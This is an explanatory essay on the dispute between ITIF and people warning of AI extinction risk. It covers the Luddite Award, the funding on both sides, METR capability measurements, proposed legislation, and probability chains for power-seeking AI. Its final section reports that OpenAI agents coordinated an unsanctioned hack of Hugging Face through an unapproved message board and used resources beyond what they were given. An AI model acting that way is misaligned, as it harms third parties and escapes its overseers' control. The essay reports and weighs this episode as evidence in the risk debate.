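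Finally, the critics wrote that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate had intensified. They cited the billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, a large share of it from one of the people ITIF had called Luddites, and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for research on beneficial AI. They also argued that if nobody did the safety work, a local failure of control like the stock market's "Flash Crash" could reduce public confidence and slow AI research, the outcome Atkinson feared.

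ITIF's January announcement only repeated that alarm was likely to erode support. The 2015 figures didn't refute this, since most of the money Russell and Tegmark cited was private and Atkinson worried a lot about legislators. But the figures gave ITIF a reason to provide some evidence of the harm it predicted.

### Journalists and computing professionals

Most of the press criticism was about the label "Luddite" rather than the probability of extinction. Gizmodo wrote that people should be free to warn of danger without ITIF calling them Luddites. It said ITIF had an "unwavering faith" that societies adapt to their technologies, and noted that humanity had survived nuclear weapons only so far. It accepted that robots might save soldiers' lives, but doubted they could tell combatants from civilians.

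The online magazine Inverse ran two articles. Blum's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* said that Musk, a capitalist and industrialist, was a Luddite under "no plausible definition". Patel's *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'* was more sympathetic to ITIF. He thought the label impeded a discussion people ought to be having, but also that public fear was overblown and that open letters fed it.

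Both writers believed ITIF was attacking the July letter on weapons. This left Patel in an odd position, because he wrote that the other nominees deserved the prize more and listed first the campaign to ban killer robots, the subject of the July letter.

In WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing*, the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack admitted that she knew almost nothing about AI, but she was alarmed that the belligerence of American politics was spreading to scientific debate. Her best example was nuclear power, where she argued that scientists' doubts had kept research on renewable energy going while the plants were being built, so that caution had produced innovation. ITIF could easily read the same history as a case of fear holding back a useful source of energy.

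Lewis Perelman published the most thorough attack on the prize on Medium in February 2016, and ACM Ubiquity reposted it on 31 March. He compared the Luddite Award to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out monthly from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule wasteful government spending. Proxmire often targeted publicly funded research, and critics often accused his awards of harming science. Perelman cited Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, who argued that the fear of public humiliation made researchers less willing to take risks.

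Perelman also attacked what he took to be ITIF's premise, that all innovation is good. If innovation is good whatever its purpose, he wrote, then terrorist and criminal networks are models of best practice. He asked whether the people behind the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, or the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, were "all mere Luddites". These examples show that a person can favour restricting one technology without being hostile to technology in general, but they don't establish that AI is a similar case. Scientists had measured the loss of ozone before governments signed the protocol, while ITIF objects that nobody has comparable evidence for the risk of extinction from AI.

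He didn't reject ITIF's whole outlook. In ACM Ubiquity he dismissed alarms about vaccination and genetically modified organisms as unsubstantiated or bogus, and said that the honest response to a distorted worry is to point out the errors. He didn't entirely follow his own advice, since he also remarked that Atkinson had, to his knowledge, made no substantive contribution to science or technology.

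### What the Luddites wanted

Some writers think ITIF also misunderstands the original Luddites. In *Warding Off General Ludd*, Loeb criticized the 2014 awards, when AI was not yet on the list. ITIF's targets that year included the National Rifle Association, for opposing smart guns, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Loeb concluded that ITIF really objected to regulating technology but found it safer to insult Luddites than to say so. He relied on the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote that the Luddites were resisting employers' freedom to destroy the customs of the trade, whether by machinery, factories or unrestricted competition. ITIF had attributed all ideological Luddism to a longing for a simpler life, which does not describe Musk well.

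Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and the author of *Blood in the Machine*, describes the wide frame, a machine that let less skilled workers make stockings from pieces of cloth stitched together. The stockings were cheaper and fell apart sooner. As NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) recounts, the workers first appealed to their employers in letters to Nottingham newspapers. When this failed, they made threats and took hammers to the machines. The state then sent in the army and made machine-breaking a capital crime. In the podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant says that the change of "Luddite" into an insult was "very purposeful", because it let industrialists dismiss their opponents as fools. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* draws on his book and gives a similar account. Merchant objects to the common use of the word, and NPR's recent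 example of that use comes from the investor David Friedberg, not ITIF.

Atkinson (2025) offers a reply to the sympathetic history in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, though he aimed it at pessimists about AI and jobs. He disputes the claim that British workers waited half a century to benefit from mechanisation, citing one study that found large material gains after 1820 and another that found little change in labour's share of income between 1820 and 1870. He also points out that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, so there was little new output for anyone to capture.

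This may well be right about the average worker, but it doesn't tell us much about the Luddites. Their rebellion ended in 1817, before the period either study covers. They were also skilled workers in particular trades, and an average can hide their losses. Atkinson still uses "neo-Luddite" in the essay, now for "anti-corporate activists" who he says want to slow or stop AI. These activists resemble the historical Luddites because they worry about jobs and about who profits, unlike Hawking, who worried about the survival of the species.

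### Money on both sides

Perelman suggested that a few technology companies provided most of ITIF's funding and that the award was perhaps meant to please them. Reporters raised the funding again when Castro answered the pause letter in 2023. One story, which ITIF reproduces as *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’*, called the Center for Data Innovation an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google. Another, ITIF's *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023), described ITIF as "industry-funded".

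ITIF discloses its corporate support in *Our Supporters*, which lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. In July 2026 they included Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with drug makers, telecoms firms, railways, several foundations and one anonymous donor. ITIF doesn't say how much each gave, so the list doesn't show what share comes from companies that build AI. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020) records a grant of $100,000 over two years for general support. ITIF says its code of ethics requires editorial independence.

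Two of the donors don't fit a simple theory that ITIF's funders determine its positions. They are Musk's company, SpaceX, and Anthropic, whose chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026 and whose researchers' warnings Castro disputed that same week. ITIF evidently does contradict its donors. But AI companies don't all want the same policy, so an organisation that takes money from most of them will contradict some of them whatever it says.

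ITIF's side has made a similar charge. Grady and Castro had made it against Yudkowsky's institute, and in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made it against the whole movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. She identifies Open Philanthropy, the funder set up by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as by far the largest of these donors.

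Some of this money reaches Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, which Moskovitz runs with his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023 to the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

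People on each side say the other has more money, but the sums they cite measure different things. According to Fortune (2023), Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, across all issues. Weiss-Blatt's billion covers several donors and hundreds of organisations, including university laboratories that do technical research.

Neither sum is evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The same goes for companies that think the risk is small. Money can explain why an argument gets a hearing in Washington, and it's a good reason to check the argument carefully. Funding matters most when people ask to be trusted. Anyone can inspect Castro's five-step chain,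 whoever paid for it. The extinction statement gives no reasons and relies on the standing of its signatories, so it is more reasonable to ask what they stand to gain.

### Replies since 2023

ITIF's recent work on extinction has attracted much less published criticism than the award did. Nobody appears to have answered Omaar's Senate statement or Castro's 2026 essay as Russell and Tegmark answered Atkinson. There are plenty of general defences of AI safety, such as the forum discussion *The technology bucket error*, but they aren't replies to ITIF. The lack of replies is hard to interpret, since critics may think the arguments weak, prefer to argue with people who run AI companies, or not have read ITIF's work.

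ITIF has moved towards Amodei on one practical question, AI safety standards. According to a summary in ITIF's *Publications*, Castro argued in an article of 2 October 2026 that antitrust law should let competing companies work together on them. Amodei's plan also includes common standards, though Castro still opposes its limits on the pace of progress.

The next day Atkinson, who had retired as president but was still a senior fellow, took part in a debate at George Washington University. ITIF's *Debate* (2026) lists two speakers on each side, with Atkinson against the motion that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. No account of his opponents' speeches seems to be available. The motion was much broader than the dispute over extinction, so someone who shared Soares's worry about a five percent chance could have voted either way.

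## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

ITIF and its critics both want more research on AI safety. They disagree about how soon dangerous AI could arrive, whether warning people about it does harm, what to learn from earlier scares over technology, and what governments should do about a danger nobody can measure.

### How soon, and whether it matters

In December 2015, Atkinson said fully autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away. No such machine appeared in the following decade, so his forecast hasn't been proved wrong yet. But AI has moved towards autonomy much faster than a forecast of about a century would suggest.

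The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

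The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which rest on a few attempts or rough estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

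The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, the recent gains, which are well above half an hour, were harder than the earlier ones.

Even specialists struggle to forecast a year ahead. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she thought her guess was much too low. The November figure was close to that guess, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

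None of this amounts to full autonomy. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on checkable tasks of that length. METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, though the newest models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR has few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

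Agents' time horizons also look much shorter on real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure, though OpenAI's researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

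Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a stricter standard, 80 percent success, and found that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of real tasks by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. He acknowledges that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

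The date matters partly because AI able to do AI research might improve itself very quickly, as Bostrom argued. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) collected several doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson thought innovation was too widely spread for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, and the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more effort reliably speeds up a technology's progress.

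METR has since measured something close to what they were arguing about. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, The Rundown AI reports. It wasn't a controlled experiment, and a doubling of pace is still far from an explosion. But the result led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team working without AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, though it adds that people still set priorities and decide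 whether to deploy a system.

Records of long, unsupervised projects inside AI companies would do most to settle when highly intelligent systems will arrive, but not whether the timing matters. Like Russell and Tegmark, Brundage thought in 2015 that safety research should start at once even if such systems were decades away, and he complained about articles that responded to Musk and Gates by listing the limits of existing AI.

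That argument assumes researchers can do useful work before the systems exist. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak to teach much about alignment. This suggests that some of the work had to wait, but not that all of it did.

### Whether alarm harms progress

Atkinson feared that talk of extinction would reduce research funding, but in the private sector funding rose. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion.

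These sums are much larger than the investments that Russell and Tegmark cited in 2015, but they are also private money rather than the public funding Atkinson had in mind, and much of it is for data centres and equipment. Spending might also have grown even faster without the warnings, though a rise of up to 80 percent in one year makes it hard to believe that investors were frightened. A fairer test would track public research budgets, or the use of AI in hospitals and small firms, and compare places where people took the warnings seriously with places where they didn't.

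ITIF has a stronger case on legislation. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, in addition to the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. Castro wants Congress to override stronger state laws, but none of the three proposals would do so, and none has passed.

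Atkinson's prediction that alarm would lead to restrictions therefore looks reasonable, but it is hard to separate the effect of alarm from the effect of events. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and models had become good enough at hacking for Castro to call the threat real. Legislators would have had reasons to act even if nobody had mentioned extinction. A restriction also isn't automatically a harm. ITIF considers a law that slows development a harm caused by the warnings, while many of the people who gave the warnings would say such a law was their aim. The two sides therefore can't agree on how much harm the warnings did until they agree on how dangerous AI is.

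The clearest case of a warning that slowed development is Anthropic's own. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue. If the estimate is right, the pause barely slowed progress. Its value depends on how Anthropic's staff use the six weeks.

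ITIF could strengthen its argument by showing that the warnings caused a specific loss, such as a cancelled research programme or a useful product that was never released.

### Whether past panics are a guide

Grady and Castro based their tech panic cycle on recorded sound, printed books and films. Marcel2, an Effective Altruism Forum user, objected that arguments like theirs ignore cases in which people had legitimate reasons for fear, especially nuclear weapons. Marcel2 also asked whether the people who gave each warning were building the technology themselves, and whether their claims could have survived scrutiny at the time.

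AI differs from the phonograph in who gave the warning. Sousa was a composer whose income was at stake, while the signatories of the extinction statement included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, since some of the physicists who made the bomb possible were among the first to warn about it. But they feared what governments would do with a weapon that worked as designed, so the precedent supports fears of misuse better than fears of a machine with its own aims.

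People who build a technology can also be wrong about its dangers. In his essay for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro mentions "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the world. Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology, named the scenario, and nothing like it has happened.

History also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it. Every such prediction on the list must therefore be a false alarm or still undecided, whatever the odds were. Marcel2 mentioned this but thought it less important than the missing cases. Another forum user, who had worked in industrial safety, thought it mattered a great deal, and added that a disaster people work hard to prevent can look like a false alarm afterwards, as the Y2K computer bug does to many people. People do survive smaller disasters, so we could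 still learn from the record of those warnings.

Marcel2 suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile a dataset of past warnings. Several people in AI safety had said they knew of none, and Marcel2 still hadn't found one when the industrial-safety user asked again later. Neither ITIF nor its critics appear to rely on such a dataset today. They argue from examples they chose themselves, such as the phonograph and the bomb. A list compiled under rules fixed in advance would be better evidence than more examples of this kind.

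The Large Hadron Collider, which both Omaar and Castro cite, is a better comparison than the phonograph because the fear was that it would end the world, and that idea came from physicists. Physicists could answer the fear by pointing out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's beams have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable natural evidence about the safety of superintelligence.

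Even a good answer leaves some doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument is watertight. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

As an invented example, suppose physicists calculate that the risk of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the collider and concluded that its risks were larger than the official estimates, though not necessarily large. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't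 refute them, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too.

Nobody has a calculation like the physicists' for AI. The collider case shows that a frightening scenario from experts can fail to happen, which is enough to support Castro's claim that such a scenario isn't evidence of its own likelihood. But it gives no reason to think that the risk from AI is similarly small. The possibility of flawed reasoning also applies to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, which could be far too high. It matters most for tiny estimates, though, because even a small chance of error can be much larger than the estimate itself.

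### Whether an unmeasured risk should guide policy

Castro's strongest claim is that nobody has an empirical basis for any estimate of the risk. His five-step chain is compatible with either a remote risk or a terrifying one, depending on the probability assigned to each step. If each step has a 10 percent chance, the total is 0.001 percent. At 50 percent each, the total is about 3 percent, and at 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent.

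Each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people who forget this can easily set it too low. Someone who looks at AI today and gives every step 20 percent gets a total of about 0.03 percent. But the last three figures are the chances that a vastly more capable system with hostile aims could gain resources, escape notice and overcome what remains in its way. If that person would put each of those at 60 percent once such a system existed, the total rises 27-fold, to nearly 0.9 percent. The correction can also lower the total, for instance if people become much more watchful after the first signs of trouble.

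The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each of his six probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% |
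| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The outcome he considers is broader than Castro's because it includes people losing control of their future without dying out, and his deadline is decades later than Hubinger's. His figures are also judgements rather than measurements, and a reader who changes only the third premise, from 40 percent to 10, gets a total of about 1.3 percent. Castro's objection still applies, but because Carlsmith gives a probability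 for each premise, readers can see exactly where a sceptic would have to disagree with him, which they couldn't see from a single overall figure.

Castro's five-step chain also leaves out some of the dangers. Omaar described two to the Senate, an engineered pathogen and an upset nuclear balance, that don't require a machine with its own aims. Any risk from these adds to the risk from the five steps.

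Better data alone won't settle what governments should do. Soares's remark about a five percent chance relies on the size of the loss, and in a world of eight billion people, even the 0.001 percent example comes to 80,000 expected deaths. But an invented probability can't justify a policy, however large the possible loss. A more workable approach is to ask how high the risk must be to justify each measure, given its drawbacks. Tests for dangerous capabilities are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is very low, and ITIF supports them. A ban on superintelligence would give up a great deal, so it needs a much stronger case.

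Much of the dispute depends on Castro's argument that more capable models may help make AI safe. OpenAI also argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment, but says this doesn't justify pursuing rapid self-improvement. Researchers could test Castro's argument by checking whether, from one generation of models to the next, safeguards improve faster than the abilities they have to contain.

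### Whether developers will build only safe systems

ITIF argued in 2016 that human-level machines would stay under control because people would never build them unless they were largely safe. Marcel2 gives the usual economic objection in a memo about the theft of AI models, arguing that most of the harm falls on outsiders and that a company that spends less on protection may out-compete one that spends more. Companies do lose customers and face lawsuits when products fail, so the market offers some protection, but it works best for failures small enough to learn from.

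METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a days-long hack of Hugging Face through a shared message board that nobody had approved. This is strong evidence against the assumption that a leading developer can tell in advance whether its systems are safe. It also bears on Castro's third and fourth steps, since the agents used resources nobody had meant them to have and people failed to contain them in time. Castro understated the case when he wrote three weeks later that researchers had demonstrated parts of the chain in controlled settings, because this attack reached a real company.

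But the episode doesn't show that AI is likely to cause extinction. The agents broke into a computer platform, but there is no sign that they wanted to harm people, and they came nowhere near overcoming every obstacle a hostile superintelligence would face. We also can't estimate how often such incidents happen from a single case.

A longer record of incidents and near misses, with outside inspectors to check it, would show how often developers misjudge their own systems. Castro's audits and Amodei's outside evaluators could both help supply that record, so the two sides are close on this point. Publishing the evidence is harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors.
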